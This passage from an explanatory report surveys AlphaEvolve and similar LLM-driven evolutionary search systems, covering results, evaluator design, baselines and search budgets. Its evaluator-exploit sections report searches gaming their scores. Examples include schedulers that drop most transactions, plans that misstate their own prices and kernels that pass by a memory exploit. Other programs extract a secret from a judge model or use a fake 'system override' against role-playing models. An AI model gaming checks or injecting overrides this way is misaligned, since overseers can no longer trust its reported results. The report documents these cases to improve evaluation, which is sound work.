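Igor Kaporin probably preceded AlphaEvolve in finding a method that multiplies 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. His paper appeared in November 2024, six months before the AlphaEvolve white paper, and Moran and colleagues treat his method as a complex one with 48 multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, also note that Kaporin had already announced a similar result. Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve's method as the first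 advance on Strassen's for such matrices in 56 years, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still credits AlphaEvolve with the first 48-multiplication method.

*Matrix multiplication update*, a mathematics blog post, describes an older method by Shmuel Winograd that needs 48 multiplications, and *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, cites a 1970 method by Abraham Waksman that needs 46. These methods don't undermine the claim, because they rely on ab being equal to ba, which holds for numbers but not for matrices. They therefore cannot work on blocks, and Novikov and colleagues exclude them for this reason.

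AlphaEvolve's method has an advantage over Kaporin's because it can be rewritten to work in ordinary real arithmetic. Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that removes its complex numbers and leaves only fractions. Moran and colleagues later proved that no such transformation can make Kaporin's method real or turn AlphaEvolve's into a method with only whole-number weights. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, then reduced the rounding errors. When Epoch AI listed the problem as unsolved in August 2026, nobody had reached 47 multiplications outside arithmetic modulo 2.

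None of this makes computers multiply matrices faster in practice, because the new method needs many more additions. According to the forum post, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1,264 additions before simplification and Strassen's uses 318, which careful rewriting cuts to 132. For large n × n matrices, Dumas and colleagues reduced their version of the new method to about 7n^2.792 operations in total, while Strassen's method with 132 additions takes about 5n^2.807. The new method needs fewer operations only when the matrices have several billion rows. The result therefore doesn't directly affect the cost of training Gemini, where AlphaEvolve's gains came from other discoveries.

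Specialised searches without a language model have since found many more methods of this kind. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) describes a search that starts from a correct method and moves through a network of other correct methods. Most moves keep the number of multiplications the same, but a few reduce it. The search found better methods for about thirty sizes. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) matched AlphaEvolve's 96 multiplications for 4 × 4 × 8 using only the weights −1, 0 and 1, whereas AlphaEvolve had needed complex numbers. *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (June 2026) improved on earlier documented results for 207 sizes. Most of those must be sizes that AlphaEvolve never tried, so the counts can't be compared directly. But AlphaEvolve's advantage over these specialised tools was short-lived, and its greater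 strength is that the same system works on very different problems.

### Results on other mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve on more than 50 curated problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. For many of them, each candidate was a program that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to search for an improvement on the best construction so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the constructions it matched may already have been the best possible. Several of the advances were small. For the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping, AlphaEvolve raised the best known arrangement in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593. In a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers, it lowered a bound from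 0.380926 to 0.380924. Two mathematicians outside the company, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to pose them, so a less experienced user might see a lower success rate.

### What happens without each part

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time (ablation). They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, and ran each version three times.

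| Part removed | What the reduced version did | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Background in the prompt | Left out the information about the problem | Both |
| Evolving prompts | Did not let the model suggest its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file editing | Evolved only the measure of error | Matrix multiplication |
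| Stronger model | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

Every reduced version did worse than the full system, and Novikov and colleagues conclude that each part contributes significantly. The tests are only weak evidence for ranking the parts, because each version had just three runs. The results are also curves of a combined score, which is hard to translate into multiplications saved or spheres added.

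The poor result without whole-file editing fits the changes made in the successful program. Its 15 mutations altered the optimizer, the starting weights, the settings and the measure of error, while the reduced version could have altered only the measure of error.

The comparison with a single small model matters most for self-improvement, because FunSearch had shown no benefit from larger models. AlphaEvolve does better with a mixture of small and large models than with a small one alone, which is some evidence that larger models now help. But a mixture also produces more varied suggestions than a single model, so part of the benefit may come from variety. The test also does not measure how much a new generation of Gemini improves the search over the previous one, which is what compounding depends on.

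Both tasks are mathematical. Novikov and colleagues did not run ablations on data-centre scheduling, kernels, chip design or compiled code, the areas where AlphaEvolve's results can lower the cost of AI. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the scheduling rule that Google uses in its data centres, so finding it may not have required all the parts in the table.

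## What an evaluator must do and how it fails

AlphaEvolve works on problems ranging from sphere arrangements to data-centre scheduling, but someone must first write an evaluator for each one. Novikov and colleagues call this the system's main limitation. Many problems in mathematics and computer science allow an automatic evaluator. In the natural sciences, researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments, and AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need a person at a laboratory bench. Within AI research, a kernel's speed can similarly be measured automatically, but nobody has a reliable script for scoring which research project should get next year's computing resources.

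### What makes a good score

An evaluator's score must rise in small steps as a program gets better at the real task, so that partial progress counts. The score must also take little compute to calculate, and a program that gives wrong answers must not be able to get a high score.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find how many identical cylinders can all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch, gives a near miss no more credit than a wide gap. The search was faster and more successful when the score depended on the distances between the cylinders.

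Another of their evaluators scored accurately but tested too few cases. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. They prompted AlphaEvolve for a method that works on every grid size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36 × 36. AlphaEvolve found the best possible tilings for those sizes, but its results on other sizes were erratic.

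A score can also lead to an uninteresting answer. In a search for a counterexample to a conjecture in graph theory, a completely uniform object exactly meets the conjectured limit but doesn't break it, so a search can easily settle there. Georgiev and colleagues added a penalty for anything close to uniform but still found no counterexample.

### What 1,000 tests cost

The evaluator's running time limits how many candidates a search can test. The table shows the time and cost of testing 1,000 candidates, assuming that a machine costs $2 an hour and that the work divides evenly among machines.

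| Time per candidate | On one machine | On 100 machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 10 seconds | $0.56 |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 10 hours | $2,000 |
| 100 hours | 11 years | 42 days | $200,000 |

Spreading 100-hour tests over many machines makes them practical for AlphaEvolve but doesn't lower their cost. At $2 an hour of computing, $2,000 pays for 3.6 million one-second tests, enough for a search on FunSearch's scale, but only ten 100-hour tests, too few for evolution to make much progress. Testing 5,000 candidates for 100 hours each would cost $1 million, which makes sense only if the target is something as expensive as training a large model.

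AlphaEvolve can reduce total evaluation time with an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests. A candidate reaches the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones. Suppose a one-hour trial eliminates nine in ten of 1,000 candidates before a 100-hour test. The trials take 1,000 hours and the full tests 10,000, so the total is 11,000 hours instead of 100,000. But the trial may poorly predict how a candidate would do on the full test. A trial on a small neural network, for example, would eliminate a training method that helps only large ones.

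A test that takes less compute can also be less precise. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for polynomials whose size stays nearly constant around a circle, they had the evaluator sample each polynomial at a limited number of points, and they rechecked the finished polynomials on a finer grid.

### Keeping wrong programs out

Google's engineers scored thousands of new scheduling rules in a simulator that replays past workloads, because trying them on live data centres would be too risky. They then tested the best rule on recent workloads held out from the search, but if this test used the same simulator, it couldn't reveal the simulator's mistakes.

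When AlphaEvolve edits code that already works, the evaluator can compare the new version with the old one. Novikov and colleagues did this for compiled code, running both versions on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare failures. If a bug affects one input in a million, 1,000 random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time. Human experts therefore checked that the final version was correct for every possible input.

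A safer approach is to let the search change only parts of a program that cannot make the answer wrong. For one of Gemini's kernels, AlphaEvolve could change how the matrices were split into tiles but not the multiplication itself, so a bad candidate could only be slow. Likewise, the scheduling rule only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job. Engineers call such programs correct by construction. But the restriction also excludes any improvement that needs a change elsewhere, much as the fixed form of FunSearch's cap set search ruled out the construction that later beat it.

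### Evaluator exploits

An evaluator exploit is a candidate that scores well through a gap in the evaluator without doing the intended task. *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a comparison of three evolutionary search methods. For each of three workloads, a program had to order 100 database transactions so that they all finished as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish.

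The highest-scoring program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. It had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. The best program that scheduled all 100 had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. The evaluator checked that the transactions a program listed were in a valid order, but not that it had listed all 100. A held-out test on new workloads would not have caught this, because skipping 99 transactions works just as well on those.

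A different method produced a less obvious exploit. Its best program left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in one workload and completed the other two workloads. It scored 4,973, only 13% above the best complete schedule, so the gain could easily pass for ordinary progress.

Oved and colleagues kept both scores in their results so that others could compare them with earlier papers, and noted that the evaluator needed a check for missing transactions. The next month, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reran the winning programs and checked their output for a follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. One method had appeared to do 5.06 times as well on this task as asking the model for fresh programs, but without the exploits it did 1.02 times as well.

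They audited four other tasks as well. The table shows how often the best program of a run failed the added checks.

| Task | What the original evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with as few as 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Copying data between cloud sites | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Copying data between cloud sites | Plans that misstated their own price | 2 of 113 |
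| Serving a language model | Servers that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No failures found | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points in a triangle | No failures found | 0 of 120 |

The misstated prices were the hardest to catch. The evaluator calculated each plan's cost from network data that the plan itself supplied, so a plan could list connections at a fraction of their true price. Rerunning the plan gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues found the problem only by comparing the supplied network with the real one.

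Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a more public failure in February 2025. It had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a language model and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, and had claimed that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that a Twitter user had found some kernels that escaped the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), saying that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. A fuller copy of the statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) adds that the company had strengthened its tests, which removed many of the loopholes, and was revising its paper.

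*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to a set of tests for AI-written kernels, describes the same kind of trick. A kernel that does nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its output from reused memory that still holds a correct answer. Other programs call a ready-made library function instead of a new kernel, or include a new kernel but never run it. The lab responded with stricter tests and guidance on checking whether a claimed speed is plausible.

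A plausibility check also exposes an exploit that Georgiev and colleagues encountered on the first problem they tried. The task was to find a curve that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1 unit. The evaluator estimated areas from a finite number of points, so a curve that jumped about between them could make the estimate badly wrong. AlphaEvolve always ended up with such curves. Their scores were impossibly high, since mathematicians had already proved that no curve can score above 0.411.

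Georgiev and colleagues did not return to the problem, but they say they would now allow only curves made of flat steps of fixed width and limited height. For these curves, the overlap changes linearly between shifts by a whole number of steps, so an evaluator can find the exact minimum by checking only those shifts. The same restriction worked on several related problems.

### Why stronger search finds more exploits

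A larger search has more chances to find an exploit. Two of one method's 40 runs found the scheduler that placed a single transaction per workload. A researcher who did only one of those runs would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and three runs would have raised that to 15%. Oved and colleagues say studies in this field usually report one to three runs, so a flaw like this could go unnoticed for a long time.

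The search also keeps whatever scores highest, so even a rare exploit can survive. An exploit that scores 21,277 beats a program that scores 4,386, and the search then uses the winning program in later prompts. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

The relative gain from exploiting the evaluator grows as valid improvements run out. Once the toy packing search has reached 409 boxes, it can save at most nine more with valid packings, but hundreds by leaving items out. Because the known minimum is 400, a score of 390 would prove that something was wrong. Most engineering problems have no limit that is so easy to calculate.

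It is less clear whether a better language model makes exploits more common. Oved and colleagues repeated the three computer-systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini. None of the 118 winning schedulers they checked left out a transaction, although three of the data-copying plans misstated their prices. An exploit therefore depends on the model as well as on the flaw, but two models are too few to show a trend. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a larger study, with three frontier models and thousands of attempts to improve kernels and algorithms. The study also scores the programs on held-out tasks to reveal which ones improve only on the visible tasks.

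More capable systems may also be better at noticing when a score is misleading. Chen and colleagues describe a system that worked without human help for several weeks to improve the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter language model. Its internal score kept reaching new highs while its results on an outside test stayed flat. The system then began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had the outside test for comparison.

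### Where proofs and exhaustive checks close the gap

Some evaluators leave nothing to exploit. The two geometry tasks in Oved and colleagues' audit had no failures because their evaluators check the finished arrangement directly. In the triangle task, for instance, the evaluator rejects an answer unless every point is inside the triangle. An evaluator for matrix multiplication can likewise compare every cell of the array exactly.

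Georgiev and colleagues used an exhaustive check on a problem from designing ring-shaped communication networks. AlphaEvolve had to find pairs of numbers for which every way of choosing one number from each pair leaves a large imbalance. With 15 pairs there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways to choose, and the evaluator tried them all. The search raised the best known bound from 1.1 to 1.119.

Exact checking can take more care than the search. In another problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns, one sideways and one upwards. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of small movements, so Georgiev and colleagues divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. The better of the two earlier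 designs had an estimated volume of 1.77.

Showing that a construction works for infinitely many cases requires a proof, because no finite set of tests can cover them all. For one family of problems, AlphaEvolve proposed general constructions and the evaluator measured them for many prime numbers. Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, then derived a formula for their size and a proof. In one three-dimensional case, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal proofs, rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs for four dimensions were too hard for the 2025 version of AlphaProof, and mathematicians checked those and the five-dimensional proofs by hand. Formal proof tools have become much stronger since then.

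Proofs therefore remove the risk of exploits for some problems, but only for the statement that someone chose to prove. In the tiling problem, a proof that the answer was optimal for perfect squares would not have covered other sizes. For AI infrastructure, a proof could establish that a new kernel always gives the same results as the old one, but the kernel's speed would still have to be measured on a particular chip with particular inputs.

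### From formal verifiers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a self-improving system can use, from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Few tasks have one |
| Execution feedback | Running tests or timing a program | A program can pass and still be wrong |
| Learned judge | A language model that grades answers | Its own ability limits it, and a search can exploit its errors |
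| Self-assessment | A model's confidence in its own answer | Easiest to game |

The less reliable signals apply to more tasks. Across the papers they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found that systems with more reliable signals showed stronger self-improvement, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. They place FunSearch and AlphaEvolve in the top two rows. The exploits in schedulers and kernels came from the second row, so running the code does not rule out exploits unless the tests are complete.

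In one cited experiment, which tested the bottom row on its own, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The amount of new content fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had written. A single outside check in round three got them producing new content again. The experiment measured how much the answers changed, which is only loosely related to whether they improved.

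### Language models as judges

A language model can score qualities that are hard to define in code. For example, AlphaEvolve can use one to grade how simple a program is, then either add the grade to the program's other scores or discard the program if the grade is too low. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised AlphaEvolve for this kind of evaluation.

According to Chen and colleagues, language models agree with human judges about 80% of the time. That can be good enough for comparing two chatbots over many questions, but a search for rare successes needs a much more reliable judge. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are good, and that a judge misjudges one in five of the good ones and one in five of the bad ones. It accepts 8 good candidates and 198 bad ones, so only about 4% of those it accepts are good. The errors are also systematic. Language models tend to favour longer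 answers, answers in a certain position and their own answers, and a search can end up producing whatever the judge overrates. When a system optimises hard against a learned judge, true quality improves at first and then falls.

Judging research plans is harder still. Chen and colleagues tested twelve leading models on 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, and found them consistently too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound. They concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to screen proposals alone.

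A search can exploit a weak evaluator, as Georgiev and colleagues found in one experiment with AlphaEvolve. It wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by questioning a language model that had been given the function. Testing one program took hundreds of model calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model. They instructed it never to reveal the function, but some wordings led it to repeat the formula in its answer. The highest-scoring programs were then the ones that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers stopped the leak by allowing only yes or no answers and counting any other reply as yes, but the model still often gave wrong answers.

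In a second experiment, the programs had to question three guards, some of whom might lie, and work out which door hid the best prize, $110. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the complicated questions confused the models. Clearer wording raised this to $94. Later programs told the guards to drop their roles, and one that announced a fake system override earned the full $110, so the evaluator scored a trick above the correct solution. A few lines of ordinary code could have played the guards without error, but only if the questions came in a fixed format that the code could read.

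Novikov and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of evaluation: language models would comment on high-level ideas, and code would test the resulting programs. A model that judges poorly could then waste effort or reject good ideas, but a bad program would still have to pass the tests.

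## How much evolution adds and when more search stops helping

When AlphaEvolve finds a better program, any of four things could explain it. The base model might have written the program within a few tries anyway, or the scaffold might have steered the model to it. The engineers might have posed the problem in a way that left little to find, or the search might have drawn so many samples that one succeeded by luck. A new Gemini release improves the base model immediately, and cheaper computing allows more samples, but the scaffold and the problem set-up improve only when someone works on them.

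### Evolution against simple sampling

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared evolutionary systems with two methods that each fit in a single Python file. Fresh sampling sends the model the same request every time and keeps the best answer. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, randomly selects some that ran successfully to include in the next prompts, and repeats this for a few rounds. Both methods use scores only at the end, to pick the best program.

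AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI, where Risi works and Gideoni was an intern. For the machine-learning competitions, the comparison was with AIDE, a system built for that purpose. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the system it was compared with.

| Domain | Budget for each method | Opponent | Fresh sampling | Sequential sampling |
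|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Heuristics for hard optimisation problems | 50 programs per problem | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours on one GPU | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Of these, the competitions are the closest to AI research, and fresh sampling lost eight times out of ten in them. Seeing earlier attempts clearly helped, but using an elaborate system to choose among them did not, at least at these budgets.

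In the fourth domain, the candidates were small AI scaffolds, programs that call a language model several times to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Each search scored its candidates on only about 100 answers, so it tended to pick ones that had scored well by luck. The chosen programs lost more than 10% of their accuracy on a held-out test, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the winners ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's winners had a 49% chance of beating those from fresh sampling.

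Most of the differences on the mathematical bounds were small. The table gives five of the nine, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Fresh sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's overlap problem | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
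| Points in a triangle | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling came within 4% of AlphaEvolve on eight of the nine problems and matched or beat it on four. But a 4% gap is large in this kind of mathematics, where AlphaEvolve's record on the Erdős problem improved the old bound in the sixth decimal place. None of the $20 runs reached the old bound. AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget and more expert advice, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the comparison is too rough to rank the methods precisely.

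Changing the problem set-up made a bigger difference than changing the method. For the uncertainty inequality, which limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined, every method lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to search a larger class of functions. Every method, including the two simple ones, reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt mattered too. ShinkaEvolve found its best published circle packing in all three runs with its default prompt, which includes expert advice on the problem, and in one of three with a plain description of the task.

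### Why removing evolution still hurt AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution. Their reduced version could not build on a success, so it resembled fresh sampling. Sequential sampling, which does build on earlier programs, did best among the simple methods. Both findings would make sense if accumulating changes helps and the procedure for choosing parents adds little.

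The choice of tasks also favoured evolution. Novikov and colleagues tested matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The winning matrix multiplication program needed 15 successive mutations, and a single answer written from scratch is unlikely to contain 15 improvements that depend on one another. Kissing numbers were the task on which the $20 runs fell furthest short of AlphaEvolve.

Evolution can also help in small searches. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users, giving each method ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first few draws, while three versions of evolutionary search kept improving. However, the methods were matched on the number of proposals, and an evolutionary proposal usually takes more compute.

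### Comparing methods by tokens

An evolutionary prompt gets longer as the programs in it grow, while a fresh request contains only the task description. In October 2026, Oved and colleagues measured the difference using logs from 600 GPT-5 mini runs. The runs covered three evolutionary strategies and the five tasks from their audit of evaluator exploits. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while a fresh sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolution nearly six times as many tokens on average.

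They then gave evolution and fresh sampling the same number of tokens and removed the exploits. The table shows evolution's best score divided by fresh sampling's best score, with the range across the three strategies. They also repeated parts of the test with two other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | |
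| Packing circles in a square | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | |
| Copying data between cloud sites | 0.99–1.05 | | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving a language model | 1.00 | | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage was 5% or less on every task except the triangle task, where edits to a good arrangement kept improving it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern on the two geometry tasks. But the advantage varied with the model as well as the task. On the three systems tasks, it averaged 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 2% with GPT-5 mini. Perhaps Gemini's single attempts were weaker and left more for later edits to fix, but the experiment did not test this.

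The GPT-5 mini figures probably understate evolution's advantage in longer searches. Oved and colleagues had only enough fresh samples to match about a fifth of the tokens that evolution used. Doubling the samples at that point improved the best score by 0% to 4%, while the evolutionary runs were still improving.

Tokens are also the wrong unit for comparing evolution with fresh sampling when testing is expensive. Suppose an evolutionary proposal costs 5 cents in tokens and a fresh sample costs 1 cent, but each program then needs a one-hour test at $2. The totals are $2.05 and $2.01, so sampling gets only 2% more attempts for the same money. If a search trains a neural network to test every candidate, comparing equal numbers of proposals would be close to fair.

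### How the best score grows with the budget

A researcher can use 8,000 proposals in one long search or many short ones. Oved and colleagues studied this choice in September 2026, using 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of strategy and task. The strategies included OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve; AdaEvolve, which adjusts its search as it goes; and EvoX, which also evolves the rule for choosing parents.

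If f(xᵢ,ₛ) is the score of the program that run i produced at iteration s, the best score of that run after t iterations is

Mᵢ(t) = max f(xᵢ,ₛ) over s = 1, …, t

The result of launching k runs is the largest of their k values, at a cost of k × t proposals. That result depends on which runs happen to be among the k, so Oved and colleagues averaged over every possible choice of k runs from the 40. With the 40 values sorted from lowest, m₁, to highest, m₄₀, the average can be written as

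E = Σⱼ mⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The j-th value is the best of the chosen k only if the other k − 1 all come from the j − 1 values below it.

A smaller example shows how much one lucky run can matter. Suppose four runs end with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10. A single run scores 4 on average. Of the six possible pairs of runs, three have a best score of 10, two have a best of 3 and one has a best of 2, so the better of two runs scores 38/6, or about 6.3, on average.

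Many of the real searches stopped improving early. AdaEvolve peaked at 40 iterations on transaction scheduling, but its top score there came from the exploit that skipped 99 of 100 transactions, which left further search no room to improve. EvoX gives a cleaner example on the language-model serving task, where it peaked at 60 iterations. Extra runs added almost nothing, since full runs averaged 26.254 and the best of 40 scored 26.256. AdaEvolve's best run on the same task scored 26.788, but a researcher who had used only EvoX could easily have concluded that the task was solved.

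The ranking of strategies also changed with the number of runs. On the triangle task, AdaEvolve led with one run, at 0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX, but with 40 runs EvoX led by 0.0352 to 0.0350. Going from one run to 40 raised every strategy's score by at least 15%, while the strategies never differed from one another by more than 4%. If a paper compares two methods on one run each, the difference it reports may therefore be due to chance.

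The reversal was larger on the data-copying task, where EvoX went from last to first. This result is less trustworthy, because the later audit found that EvoX's top plan had reported its own price incorrectly.

No single way of dividing the budget between runs and iterations worked best everywhere. With about 800 proposals on the serving task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The split made little difference there, since one full run of either strategy came within 0.1% of its best of 40 runs. Oved and colleagues recommend reporting results for many combinations of runs and iterations, but say that nobody can yet predict which split will work best without trying them.

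### Why searches get stuck

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated why some runs stall. On one task, recovering the equation of an oscillating system from synthetic data, they ran each method ten times for 1,000 iterations. OpenEvolve's worst run had about 1,200 times the error of its best. Runs that didn't find a good equation early rarely found one later.

They describe three failure modes. In context pollution, failed attempts fill the prompt, and the model keeps returning to the ideas behind them. In mode collapse, the search makes ever smaller changes to one solution and stops trying different ones. In weak collaboration, islands exchange programs on a fixed schedule, whether or not an exchange would help. Ellenberg and colleagues had suspected something like context pollution when several short FunSearch runs did better than one long one.

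PACEvolve has a remedy for each. It stores general ideas separately from the experiments that test them, summarises or drops the unsuccessful ones, and keeps a permanent record of failures so that the model doesn't repeat them. To detect a stalled search, it measures how much of the remaining distance to a target r each improvement covers. If the score to be minimised falls from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ, the relative progress is

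Rₜ = (sₜ₋₁ − sₜ) / (sₜ₋₁ − r)

In the toy packing problem, where r is 400 boxes, going from 430 to 421 covers 9/30, or 30%, of the remaining distance to r. Going from 413 to 409 saves fewer than half as many boxes but covers 4/13, or 31%, so the search hasn't slowed by this measure. PACEvolve keeps a running average of Rₜ. When the average falls too low, it either returns to an earlier state and discards what came after, or takes material from another island.

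Yan and colleagues added the remedies one at a time. Cleaning up the prompt improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs stayed bad. Backtracking greatly improved the worst runs but made the best ones slightly worse, and adaptive exchange between islands made up for that loss. This is decent evidence that the remedies work, but weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because a remedy can help for reasons its designers didn't have in mind. The full system's results still depended partly on luck. Its worst run beat OpenEvolve's worst, but had more than 3,000 times the error of its own best run.

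### Teams of agents instead of a population

In AlphaEvolve, fixed code selects which programs the model sees and what the system stores. A capable agent can make those choices itself. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project from November 2026 in which teams of Gemini 4 agents searched for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. Each researcher chose how to organise a team, with no requirement to use an evolutionary population. The teams ranged from a single agent improving one program to a hierarchy of specialists.

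People wrote a specification in Lean stating what the quantum program had to do and how to count the resources it used. The agents then had to supply a program with proofs that it was correct and used no more resources than they claimed. A separate verifier checked every submission. The proofs matter because ordinary computers cannot simulate most quantum programs of a useful size, so an evaluator could not test candidates by running them.

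The teams shared a wiki containing the best verified program for each problem, reusable pieces of proof and notes on dead ends. Every four hours they met in an online forum to criticise one another's ideas. This arrangement still involves some selection, since new teams could start from the best program so far, and a new program normally had to use at least 5% fewer resources to replace it. But the agents could also share a half-finished argument or a reason why an approach fails, which a database of scored programs cannot easily hold. One note explaining why a shortcut was impossible stopped two other teams from pursuing it. Across three scientific problems, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute 61% of the savings to ideas from within a team, 24% to the forum and 15% to the wiki.

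Each program's resource use is the number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, multiplied by the number of T gates, a type of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected machines. The largest reduction on a scientific problem was 11.8-fold, for a simulation of how fusion fuel absorbs energy from a fast particle. The main idea was to describe the electrons by their positions for part of the calculation and use the rule that at most two of them can share a point. The new program needs 12.8 times fewer steps, though each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates, and it uses 4,338 qubits instead of 5,650. Together these changes account for the reduction (12.8 / 1.42 × 5,650 / 4,338 ≈ 11.7).

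The reduction of more than 290-fold was for the arcsine function, a building block of larger algorithms, and it is weaker evidence about proof-writing agents. The agents began with a restricted kind of program that an ordinary computer can test in seconds. That stage alone reduced the resources needed by a factor of about 260, and the stage that relied on formal proof then removed another 11%. The agents were also compared against a design from 2018.

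Neither result shows that agent teams are better than evolution, because nobody gave AlphaEvolve the same problems, model and budget. Theorem proving offers a closer comparison. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), uses an evolutionary algorithm to coordinate several agents. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler loop with the same language model on five open problems posed by Erdős. One agent edits a proof, reads the errors from Lean and periodically condenses what it has learned into a shorter prompt. This loop got better results than the full AlphaProof Nexus for less money.

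Evolution is at a disadvantage in theorem proving because unfinished proofs have no graded score. The result may not carry over to kernels and scheduling rules, which do have one. Evolution can also be combined with an agent, as in NVIDIA's AVO, where the agent produces each mutation. Still, h1 suggests that a strong model can do much of what designers used to build into the scaffold.

### What a plateau means when the model improves

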